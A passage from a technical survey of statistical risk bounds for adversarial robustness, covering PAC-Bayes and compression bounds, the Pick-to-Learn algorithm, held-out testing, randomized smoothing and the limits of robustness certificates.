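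The VC dimension also doesn't depend on the result of training. SVR with a Gaussian kernel and no limit on the slopes has an infinite VC dimension, so VC theory gives no bound for the bands around the noisy curve, even though two of those bands had adversarial counts of only 4 and 7.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for random predictors

PAC-Bayes theory charges a predictor for its distance from a starting guess. Before seeing the data, the user spreads a probability distribution P, the prior, over the possible predictors. Training then produces a second distribution Q, the posterior, which favours predictors that fit the data. (These are not beliefs about which predictor is true, so the bound holds even if the prior is a poor guess.) The charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

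KL(Q‖P) = E[ln(Q(h)/P(h))],

where the average is over predictors h drawn from Q. It is zero if training leaves the prior unchanged. If the prior is spread evenly over 1,000 predictors and the posterior puts all its weight on one, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9.

One common form of the bound holds for every posterior at once, with confidence 1 − β:

risk(Q) ≤ empirical risk(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/β)) / 2N).

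Here risk(Q) is the average risk of a predictor drawn at random from Q. A sharper version is better when there are few errors. With none at all, it gives

risk(Q) ≤ 1 − exp(−(KL(Q‖P) + ln((N+1)/β)) / N).

For N = 500 and β = 10⁻⁴, the bound is 0.030 if the divergence is zero, 0.044 if it is 6.9 and 0.068 if it is 20. A tight bound therefore requires a prior that turns out to be close to the posterior. Many users train the prior on part of the data, in which case only the rest counts towards N.

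The formula works for any loss between 0 and 1, so one could set the loss to 1 whenever a predictor fails at some point in a case's adversarial region. The bound would then cover the true adversarial risk of a random predictor drawn from Q. A majority vote over Q has at most twice that risk, because wherever the vote fails, at least half of the predictors fail too. The difficulty is finding the worst point in each region for every predictor that Q might produce.

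*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) avoids this search by bounding two other risks. The averaged adversarial risk is the probability that one randomly drawn perturbation makes the vote fail, and the averaged-max risk is the probability that at least one of n drawn perturbations does. Neither can exceed the worst-case risk, so the worst-case risk may be higher than an upper bound on either.

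These risks can differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose every new case has harmful perturbations, but they make up a millionth of the region from which perturbations are drawn. The worst-case risk is then 1, the averaged risk is one in a million, and the averaged-max risk for 100 draws is about one in 10,000.

In their experiments, Viallard and colleagues draw perturbations likely to do harm. They run projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts an image to increase the classifier's loss, and then add a little random noise to get 100 versions. The classifiers combine the votes of decision trees to tell handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of digit images. The researchers use about 7,000 images to build the trees and the prior, and another 5,000 to train the posterior and compute the bounds at 95% confidence. The perturbations have a length of about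 1.

| Training | Averaged risk on test images | Bound | Averaged-max risk on test images | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.263 | 0.577 | 0.325 | 0.684 |
| Images with uniform noise | 0.151 | 0.355 | 0.190 | 0.454 |
| Attacked images | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.137 |

All the bounds are below 1 and rank the three kinds of training correctly, so they would help a user choose among defences. They are weaker as certificates because the 100 versions of an image all lie close to the result of one attack, which targeted the prior vote instead of the final one. When Viallard and colleagues attacked the final vote in the last row directly, the vote failed on 2.8% of the test images, slightly more than either sampled risk, and a stronger attack might find more failures.

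### Rebuilding the predictor from a few cases

Compression bounds apply when a predictor can be rebuilt from a small part of its training data. If 4 of 500 training cases are enough, the other 496 can serve almost as a test set. They are not quite a fair test, because the training procedure selected which four to keep. A general bound that Bazinet and colleagues use corrects for this by counting all 2.6 billion ways of choosing 4 cases from 500. With no errors on the other 496, the upper bound is 0.20 at β = 10⁻⁴.

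The bound that Paccagnan and Tirlea proved to be the best possible gives 0.042 for the same four cases. It applies only if the selection has the preference property, meaning that removing any of the unselected cases doesn't change the selection. Convex programs like SVR have this property.

Non-convex programs can also have this property if the solver finds the global optimum and breaks ties consistently. *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup* (Garatti and Campi, 2023) develops the scenario approach for such programs when training may leave some constraints violated. The border no longer determines which cases to count, because a point well inside the band may affect the solution. A safe count therefore consists of the cases that fail plus enough others to reproduce the solution. Any subset that reproduces it gives an upper bound, but checking a candidate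 subset requires solving the non-convex program again.

Neural network training satisfies none of these conditions. It stops at whatever solution it reaches, and removing almost any case changes the final weights a little, so nearly all N cases would count as influential.

### The Pick-to-Learn algorithm

Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, solve this problem by controlling which cases the training algorithm sees. The user supplies any training algorithm, a starting predictor, a yes-or-no test of whether a predictor handles a case, and a measure of how badly it does. The procedure is:

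1. Begin with the starting predictor and an empty list T.
2. Test the current predictor on every training case that is not in T.
3. If it handles them all, stop and return the predictor and T.
4. Otherwise, move the case it handles worst into T.
5. Train on the cases in T only, and go back to step 2.

The number of cases in T replaces the count, and the risk is at most the corresponding upper bound with confidence 1 − β.

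In the factory example, Pick-to-Learn could start from the guess, made before weighing anything, that all nine parts weigh exactly 50 grams. Training returns the interval from the lightest to the heaviest part in T. The part furthest from 50 grams weighs 49.1 grams, so it enters T first. The 50.7-gram part enters next. The interval then contains all nine weights, so Pick-to-Learn stops with two parts in T.

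The selection has the preference property because, if we delete some cases that never entered T and rerun the procedure, it selects the same cases in the same order and stops at the same point. At each step, the worst case in the larger data set is still present, so it is also the worst in the smaller one.

If the final predictor fails on a new case, including that case in the training set would have changed T. The risk is therefore no higher than the probability that a new case changes T, which the compression bound limits. But a case that the final predictor would have handled may also enter T, because an early predictor does badly on it. Such cases raise the count without raising the risk, so the upper bound is looser and Pick-to-Learn gives no lower bound on the risk.

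A good starting predictor reduces the number of these unnecessary selections. Paccagnan and colleagues train it on part of the data and run the procedure on the rest. They tested the method, without an adversary, on a network that decides whether a handwritten digit is below 5. They used only 1,000 images in each of 60 trials and measured the true error rate on another 10,000. The table gives the averages for the best division of the data under each method, at 96.5% confidence.

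| Method | Upper bound | Error rate on the 10,000 images | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 0.143 | 0.072 | 2 minutes |
| Held-out test set | 0.129 | 0.079 | 5 seconds |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.177 | 0.088 | 4 minutes |

Pick-to-Learn gave the best classifier, but the held-out test set gave the best bound. The network had three hidden layers of 600 nodes each, which is far too large for norm-based bounds to be useful at this sample size.

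### Pick-to-Learn under attack

*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) extends the procedure so that the user can train for one goal and certify another. The user may stop the procedure for any reason, such as reaching a fixed number of cases. The user then tests the final predictor on all the cases outside T and collects those that fail in a second list, U. The upper bound computed from the total number of cases in T and U holds with confidence 1 − β.

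Their theorem covers any property that a given predictor and case either have or lack. One such property is that the predictor handles every point in the case's adversarial region, as long as the regions are fixed in advance. The theorem therefore appears to give an upper bound on adversarial risk without any change to its proof. For example, if Pick-to-Learn selects 60 of 1,000 cases and 40 of the other 940 fail under attack, the total is 100, and the adversarial risk is at most 0.146 at β = 0.001.

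In the factory, an adversary who can shift weights by 0.15 grams raises the total from 2 to 3. The interval from 49.1 to 50.7 grams contains all nine parts, but the adversary could move the 50.6-gram part outside it, to 50.75 grams. With β = 0.1, the upper bound is now 0.72. Campi and colleagues' adversarial count for this interval would consist of the same three parts.

Nobody seems to have published an adversarial version of Pick-to-Learn, and it would need more than a restatement of the theorem to be useful:

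- **An exact check for each region.** If the user only runs an attack on each case, the bound covers failures against that attack and no other. One remedy is to use a program that either proves a region safe or gives up, and to count every case on which it gives up. The bound then limits how often the program will fail to prove a new case safe, which can't be lower than the adversarial risk.
- **A small total.** The 0.143 above was for clean images. Under attack more cases fail, and only experiments can show whether T and U stay small enough for the bound to be informative.
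- **A lower bound.** This would require limiting how often a new case enters T although the final predictor handles its whole region.

Later work on Pick-to-Learn addresses other problems. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) derives compression bounds for losses that can take any value in a range, and *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) applies the algorithm to networks that learn a series of tasks. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) adapts it to active learning by replacing the exact ranking of cases with an approximate one. *Robust Learnability of Sample-Compressible Distributions under Noisy or Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) concerns learning a probability distribution from corrupted samples, and does not bound how often an attack on a finished predictor succeeds.

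### Certifying one model through another

Pick-to-Learn changes how the network is trained, which is no help to someone who already has a network. Bazinet and colleagues certify such a network f through a simpler model h that has a good bound of its own, for instance from Pick-to-Learn. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two disagree. Hence

risk(f) ≤ risk(h) + P{f and h disagree}.

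Checking for disagreement doesn't require the true answers, so new unlabelled cases are enough to bound the last term. Bazinet and colleagues apply the method to image and text classifiers, including a version of the language model GPT-2 that sorts product reviews. Their certificates are much tighter than earlier computable bounds for unmodified networks.

They do not consider attacks, but for attacks on the input the argument extends easily. If a perturbation makes f fail, then at that same perturbed input either h fails or the two models disagree:

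Risk_A(f) ≤ Risk_A(h) + P{f and h disagree somewhere in the region}.

Suppose the adversarial risk of h is at most 0.05, and the models agree throughout the regions of 500 unlabelled cases. At β = 10⁻⁴ for each bound, the adversarial risk of f is at most 0.05 + 0.018 = 0.068, with 99.98% confidence. The hard part is finding an h that agrees with f so widely, because two models can agree on nearly every clean image and still disagree somewhere near most of them. The user must also prove that the models agree over whole regions.

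### Splitting the data instead

The simplest alternative is still a held-out test set. Someone with 500 cases could train a band on 250 and check whether the adversarial regions of the other 250 stay inside it. If they all do, the upper bound is 0.036 at β = 10⁻⁴. Splitting the data seems to give a tighter bound than using all 500 points for training, since the two robust bands with the lowest counts in the simulated example of Campi and colleagues have upper bounds of 0.044 and 0.055.

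However, this compares the best possible outcome of a test with typical outcomes of counting. A band with an adversarial risk of 4/500 passes 250 tests without a failure only 13% of the time, and one with a risk of 7/500 only 3% of the time. With some failures, the comparison looks different:

| Failures or count | Upper bound, failures among 250 held-out cases | Upper bound, count among 500 training cases |
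|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.069 | 0.044 |
| 7 | 0.089 | 0.055 |

Numbers in the same row can be fairly compared, at least roughly. When the training copies lie inside the adversarial region, the symmetry behind the theorem implies that a band tested on as many new points as it was trained on will fail, on average, on about as many of them as the count. If the count stays at about 7 as the data grow from 250 to 500 points, splitting typically gives 0.089 instead of 0.055. Even if the count doubles with the data, so that 3 or 4 failures correspond to a count of 7, splitting gives 0.062 to 0.069.

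This argument does not apply to the band with a count of 4, because its training copies reach beyond the adversary's region. A point can therefore be counted without being an adversarial failure, and a test might well have fewer than four failures. A single failure among 250 gives a bound of 0.046, so splitting would improve on 0.044 only if the test had no failures.

Splitting also reduces accuracy, and retraining on all 500 cases afterwards doesn't help, because the certificate applies only to the predictor that was tested. Paccagnan and colleagues measured this loss, without an adversary, by fitting a small network to 200 points around a noisy curve. A prediction failed if it was off by more than 0.1. With a held-out test set, the average bound was 0.250 and the network failed on 17.3% of new points. With Pick-to-Learn, the figures were 0.172 and 6.4%. Splitting doesn't account for all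 of this difference, because Pick-to-Learn also kept selecting points with errors above 0.1, whereas ordinary training did not specifically target those errors.

In a similar comparison, Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues held the risk bound at about 3.4% for every method. Each method used 2,000 simulated runs of an oscillator to draw a region that should contain its final state. The typical region had an area of 0.362 with Pick-to-Learn, 0.406 with a held-out test set and 0.410 with split conformal prediction. The other two methods were each allowed to use the best of nine ways of dividing the data, with no correction to their confidence level for that choice.

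Splitting is usually better when data are plentiful. In the aircraft experiment, for example, training used only a small share of the points from the first 12 flights. The 5,000 held-out points from those flights bound the plain band's ordinary risk by about 0.021 at β = 10⁻⁴, compared with 0.032 from the count.

Splitting is also preferable when training breaks the rules that the count depends on, such as convexity, because the held-out bound holds however the predictor was trained. The user can try a thousand settings on the training half and test only the best one, without loosening the bound to account for the other 999. A test can also give a lower bound for a band that was trained against stronger attacks than the one under study, where Theorem 2 gives only an upper bound.

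The adversarial count is most useful with a few hundred expensive cases and a convex training program, because it uses every case to fit the band. Both methods need the same check of whether a region fits, so neither has an advantage when that check is hard.

| Method | What it needs | Can a user compute it? | How tight it is | Bound on worst-case adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial count | Convex training, solved exactly | Yes | 0.044 and 0.055 for counts of 4 and 7 out of 500 | Proved, with a lower bound if the training copies lie inside the region |
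| Held-out test set | Cases kept out of training | Yes | 0.036 with no failures among 250, 0.069 with four | Follows directly, with a lower bound |
| Rademacher complexity | Limits on the size of the weights | Yes | 0.77 in the linear example with 500 cases, usually vacuous for networks | Proved |
| VC dimension | A finite dimension and, for the fastest rate, a perfectly robust predictor in the class | No, because the constants are unknown | No figure for a given predictor | Proved, for a vote trained in a particular way |
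| PAC-Bayes | A prior chosen without the data used for the bound | Yes, for random or voting predictors | 0.137 for telling 1s from 7s, against sampled perturbations | Follows from the general bound if the user can find the worst case |
| Non-convex scenario theory | A global optimum and a small set of cases that reproduces it | Sometimes, by solving the program repeatedly | As for the count, if the set is small | An upper bound follows from the compression theory |
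| Pick-to-Learn | Repeated training, with any algorithm | Yes | 0.143 with 1,000 images and no attack | An upper bound appears to follow, but nobody seems to have published one |
| Certified simpler model | A simpler model that agrees with the network, and new unlabelled cases | Yes | Depends on how often the two models disagree | Follows if the user can check agreement over whole regions |

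## What the bound adds to a robustness certificate

People use the word "certificate" for three different claims about robustness:

- A local certificate covers one input. No permitted perturbation of that input changes the prediction.
- Certified accuracy covers a test set. On a stated share of its cases, the predictor is right and no permitted perturbation makes it wrong.
- A risk bound covers cases that nobody has seen yet. With confidence 1 − β, an adversary can spoil a new case with probability at most ε.

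The adversarial count gives a risk bound, but each region check used to compute the count resembles a local certificate. These checks require more elaborate tools for neural networks than for linear bands.

### Certifying one input

A classifier network scores every class and predicts the one with the highest score. To certify an image, a verifier searches the region for the correct class's smallest lead over any other class. If that lead is positive, no perturbation in the region changes the prediction.

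Finding the smallest lead exactly is NP-hard (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*). Complete verifiers can always determine whether it is positive, but their running time grows exponentially in the worst case. Incomplete verifiers calculate a lower bound on the lead and are inconclusive if that lower bound is not positive.

Interval bound propagation, the simplest incomplete method, replaces the input with an interval and passes it through the network layer by layer. A layer that multiplies by a matrix W and adds b maps an interval with centre μ and radius r to one with centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r, where |W| is the matrix of absolute values of W's entries.

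The result is safe but often too wide, because the method ignores how the values in different intervals depend on each other. Suppose two units in a network both copy an input between 0 and 2, and the correct class leads by 1 plus the first unit minus the second. The lead is always 1, but the intervals allow anything from −1 to 3, so the method cannot certify the input.

Randomized smoothing certifies a modified classifier, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability at least p > 1/2, no perturbation of Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

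The user has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies. *RRISE* (2026) describes the standard method, which uses a lower confidence bound on p with an error probability of 0.001. If σ = 0.25 and all 1,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p is 0.9931 and the certified radius is 0.62. With 10,000 copies, all in agreement, the radius is 0.80. Each certificate can be false with probability up to 0.001.

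Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that smoothing works with almost any network, while interval methods restrict the network's design and training.

### From certified images to a risk bound

Melis and colleagues trained a network to be easy to verify. They penalised poor interval bounds and trained the network to match, on attacked images, a more robust "teacher" network's answers on the clean versions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached a certified accuracy of 65.08% against an adversary who may change every colour value by up to 2/255 of its range. This was about half a percentage point above the previous best.

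| Result for the test images | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong without an attack | 20.79% |
| Right, but an attack succeeded | 10.82% |
| Right, with no successful attack and no proof | 3.31% |
| Proved right throughout the region | 65.08% |

These shares describe the images in the test set. A claim about new images needs a sampling argument. The held-out calculation provides one, under the usual condition that the test images are independent and were not used to train or choose the network.

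Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 34.92% have no proof of robustness and 31.61% have a known failure. The upper bound counts every image without a proof as a failure, and the lower bound counts only the known failures. With β = 10⁻⁴ for each bound, the adversarial risk is between 0.30 and 0.37 with 99.98% confidence. Picking the best of 100 networks on the same images would require a union bound, which would raise the upper bound only from 0.367 to 0.372.

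The same calculation on training images would not be valid, so certifying a network from its own training data would take something like Pick-to-Learn.

Unlike a local certificate, a risk bound also accounts for whether predictions are correct. A classifier that labels every image "cat" gets a local certificate for each one, because no perturbation changes its output. If the ten classes are equally common, its adversarial risk is 0.9. Cullen and colleagues give a similar example, and add that an input can be certified after an adversary has already altered it. The certificate then guarantees that small perturbations won't change the wrong answer.

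The two kinds of claim can work together at deployment. Suppose an adversary moves an image by at most r, and the user accepts the altered image only if it has a local certificate of radius r. The original image lies within that radius, so the classifier gives both images the same answer. An accepted answer can therefore be wrong only if the classifier would also have been wrong on the original. The probability that the user accepts a wrong answer is at most the ordinary risk, which the user can bound from data. (The adversary can still make the user reject many good images.)

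### Overcounting and undercounting

An incomplete verifier may fail to certify a region that is safe, so if the user counts every training point that lacks a proof, the count can be too high but never too low. An attack search or a grid can miss a harmful perturbation, so its count can be too low but never too high. If s₊ is the verifier's count, s₋ is the count from the attack or grid, and s is the true adversarial count, and all three include the points whose training copies touch or leave the band, then s₋ ≤ s ≤ s₊.

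As Campi and colleagues note, both risk-bounding functions increase with the count. Hence

ε_L(s₋) ≤ ε_L(s) ≤ Risk_A ≤ ε_U(s) ≤ ε_U(s₊).

The two inner inequalities are Theorem 1 and hold jointly with confidence 1 − β. The outer two always hold, so replacing s with s₋ and s₊ does not reduce the confidence.

Suppose an attack search on 500 training points gives a count of 24, and a verifier gives 67. At β = 10⁻⁴, the valid interval runs from 0.016 to 0.22. Using only one of the counts would be a mistake:

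- The verifier's count alone gives 0.072 to 0.22. If the true count is 24, the risk may well be 0.05, which is below this lower bound.
- The attack's count alone gives 0.016 to 0.11. If the true count is 67, the risk may well be 0.13, which is above this upper bound.

For a safety certificate, undercounting is the dangerous error. Overcounting can make the upper bound useless, but it cannot make it false.

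Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, use the same property where the true complexity is hard to find. One problem they study is deciding which power generators to run when demand is uncertain. They count the training cases that set the tightest limit on any constraint, which they can do without solving the non-convex program. This count is never below the true complexity. The software of Wooding and colleagues has the same asymmetry, since its upper bound holds for any solution it computes but its lower bound needs extra assumptions.

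The teacher network of Melis and colleagues is an extreme case of overcounting. Under attack, it classified 72.41% of the test images correctly, more than the network it taught. But the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. If the verifier did no better on the rest, we could conclude only that the teacher's adversarial risk is between about 0.26 and 1.

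Even a verifier that is sound in theory can undercount if its code is wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that earlier implementations of one kind of certifier could issue false certificates, and that an attacker could exploit this. Some relied on power iteration, an approximation that does not guarantee a safe answer. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved its code correct.

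Smoothing can also undercount vulnerable cases, because some of its certificates are false. On a held-out test set, the correction is small. If each vulnerable case has at most a 0.001 chance of a false certificate, dividing the upper bound by 0.999 corrects for it. When the count comes from 500 training points, a simple remedy is to lower the error probability to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per point. All 500 certificates are then correct with probability at least 99.99%, and in the example with 10,000 noisy copies the radius shrinks only from 0.80 to 0.74.

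### Choosing a predictor and stating a tolerable attack

Campi and colleagues see choosing among predictors as a main use of the bound when data are too valuable to set aside for testing. A user can fix the highest acceptable adversarial risk in advance and take the narrowest band whose upper bound stays below it. For the five bands in their simulated example, the choice depends on the limit:

| Highest acceptable adversarial risk | Narrowest band that qualifies | γ | Upper bound |
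|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Exaggerated, ρ = 4 | 0.4596 | 0.044 |
| 0.06 | Robust, ρ = 4 | 0.4256 | 0.055 |
| 0.12 | Plain, ρ = 4 | 0.3765 | 0.11 |
| 0.15 | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | 0.2472 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | Plain, ρ = 0.05 | 0.1998 | 0.22 |

Robust training is not always better, since a plain band meets a limit of 0.12 and is narrower than the robust band with the same ρ.

The bound's other main use is to state the strongest attack, from a list fixed in advance, that the predictor can tolerate. A certificate might guarantee, with 99.99% confidence, that errors of up to 0.2 degrees in the angle sensor can make the predictor fail on at most 5% of new cases. An engineer can compare that 0.2-degree limit directly with the sensor's specifications.

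Smoothing gives each input its own radius, so a single run covers many attack strengths. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) reports one run on 2,021 images from CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, with the evaluation plan fixed before the model processed any of them. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing was correct with a radius above 0.3 on 39.1% of the images, above 0.5 on 24.0% and above 0.7 on 11.9%. With an overall β of 10⁻⁴, the held-out calculation turns these shares into upper bounds on the adversarial risk of about 0.65, 0.80 and 0.91. The true risks may be much lower, because the bounds count every image without a large enough certificate as a failure.

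### When the adversary ignores the region

All of these guarantees hold only inside the region A, and a real attacker has no reason to stay there. Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may therefore provide "security theater". A company that believes its model is certifiably safe may neglect other defences, and an attacker needs only one perturbation that the certificate does not cover.

The attacker may also use a different measure of distance from the certificate's. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If every value changes by the same amount c, the Euclidean length of the change is c√3,072, or about 55c. A certificate of Euclidean radius 0.5 therefore covers changes of up to 0.009 in every value, or about 2.3/255. This includes the attack that Melis and colleagues studied, but an attacker who can change every value by 3/255 may succeed. A slight rotation can move an image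 much further in Euclidean distance while hardly changing how it looks.

A need not be a ball, so it could include small rotations or combine several kinds of attack. This helps only against attacks the user has thought of. If the attacker uses an attack outside A in a fraction q of cases, the probability of failure is at most Risk_A + q, but nobody can estimate q for an opponent who adapts to the defence.

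Cullen and colleagues also warn that local certificates can help an attacker by showing where not to search, and recommend sharing the certificates only with trusted users. A risk bound is safer to publish because it does not reveal which inputs are vulnerable.

They accept that partial protection is better than none, but worry that people will mistake it for complete protection. The remedy is to state A, the source of the data and the risk bound together, since the bound means little without the other two.

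### Vulnerable groups and single disasters

Adversarial risk is an average over cases drawn at random, but an attacker may be able to choose which case to attack. If the risk is 0.01 and the attacker can look through 100 independent cases, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 63%. Keeping this chance below 5% requires a risk of about 0.0005. At β = 10⁻⁴, certifying a risk that low from the adversarial count would require about 25,000 training points and a count of zero.

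A low average risk can also hide a vulnerable group. Suppose one machine makes 2% of a factory's parts, and an adversary can spoil all of those parts and no others. The adversarial risk is then 0.02. With 500 training points and β = 10⁻⁴, the lowest possible upper bound is 0.025, so even a perfect result would not rule this out. If the overall risk is at most ε, the risk within a group that makes up a share q of cases is at most ε/q. With ε = 0.025, this limits the risk to 0.05 for a group that makes up half the population, but it gives no useful limit for a group of 2%, because ε/q is greater than 1.

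The user can test a known group separately. If 180 held-out cases from the group produce no failures, the group's adversarial risk is at most 0.05 at β = 10⁻⁴. For a group that makes up 2% of the population, a random sample would need about 9,000 cases to include 180 from the group, so it is better to sample from the group directly. This does not help with groups that nobody has thought to test.

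Risk also counts all failures equally, whether the output misses the band slightly or an aircraft crashes. A user can define failure more narrowly, for example as missing the band by more than a stated margin, and bound the probability of that. But no finite sample can reduce the bound to zero. For a condition known to be critical, such as a particular angle near the stall, a local certificate is more useful because it covers that condition however rarely it occurs.

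*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) models the input distribution with a program that can generate as many inputs as needed, then estimates the risk of rare failures using a sampling method designed for very small probabilities. This method can estimate risks far below 1/N, but unlike the adversarial count, it requires a model of the inputs, and its accuracy depends on that model.

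### When the worst case is too strict

When perturbations occur naturally rather than being chosen by an opponent, counting a case as a failure because of a single harmful point may be too strict. Under probabilistic robustness, a case passes if the share of harmful perturbations is at most some tolerance κ. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents this criterion as a balance between average and worst-case performance, and *PRBench* (2025) compares 13 training methods on it.

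In the earlier case with a residual of 0.75, the disk of radius 0.2 extends outside the band with slope 1 and γ = 1. Only 2.3% of the disk's area lies outside, so the case counts as robust with κ = 0.05.

In high dimensions, the two standards can give opposite results. If the region is a ball in 100 dimensions and the band's edge is at the same distance relative to the radius, the part outside the band is less than 10⁻³² of the ball's volume. Random noise would practically never hit that part, but an attacker who follows the slope of the band would find it immediately. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on random perturbations improved probabilistic robustness but left almost no worst-case robustness.

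Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that κ gives users one more number to justify. In practice, the share of harmful perturbations also has to be estimated from random samples, which adds another error probability. They consider the resulting statements, a probability about a probability about a probability, too hard to interpret.

The counting method can probably accommodate the weaker standard. The later theorem by Carè and colleagues could be applied to the requirement that at most 5% of a case's disk lie outside the band. The user would count the points that shaped the band, plus any others with more than 5% of their disk outside it. From that count, the theorem would give an upper bound on the probability that a new case exceeds the 5% limit. If the user estimates the share of each disk outside the band by random sampling, they should count every point whose true share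 might exceed 5%.
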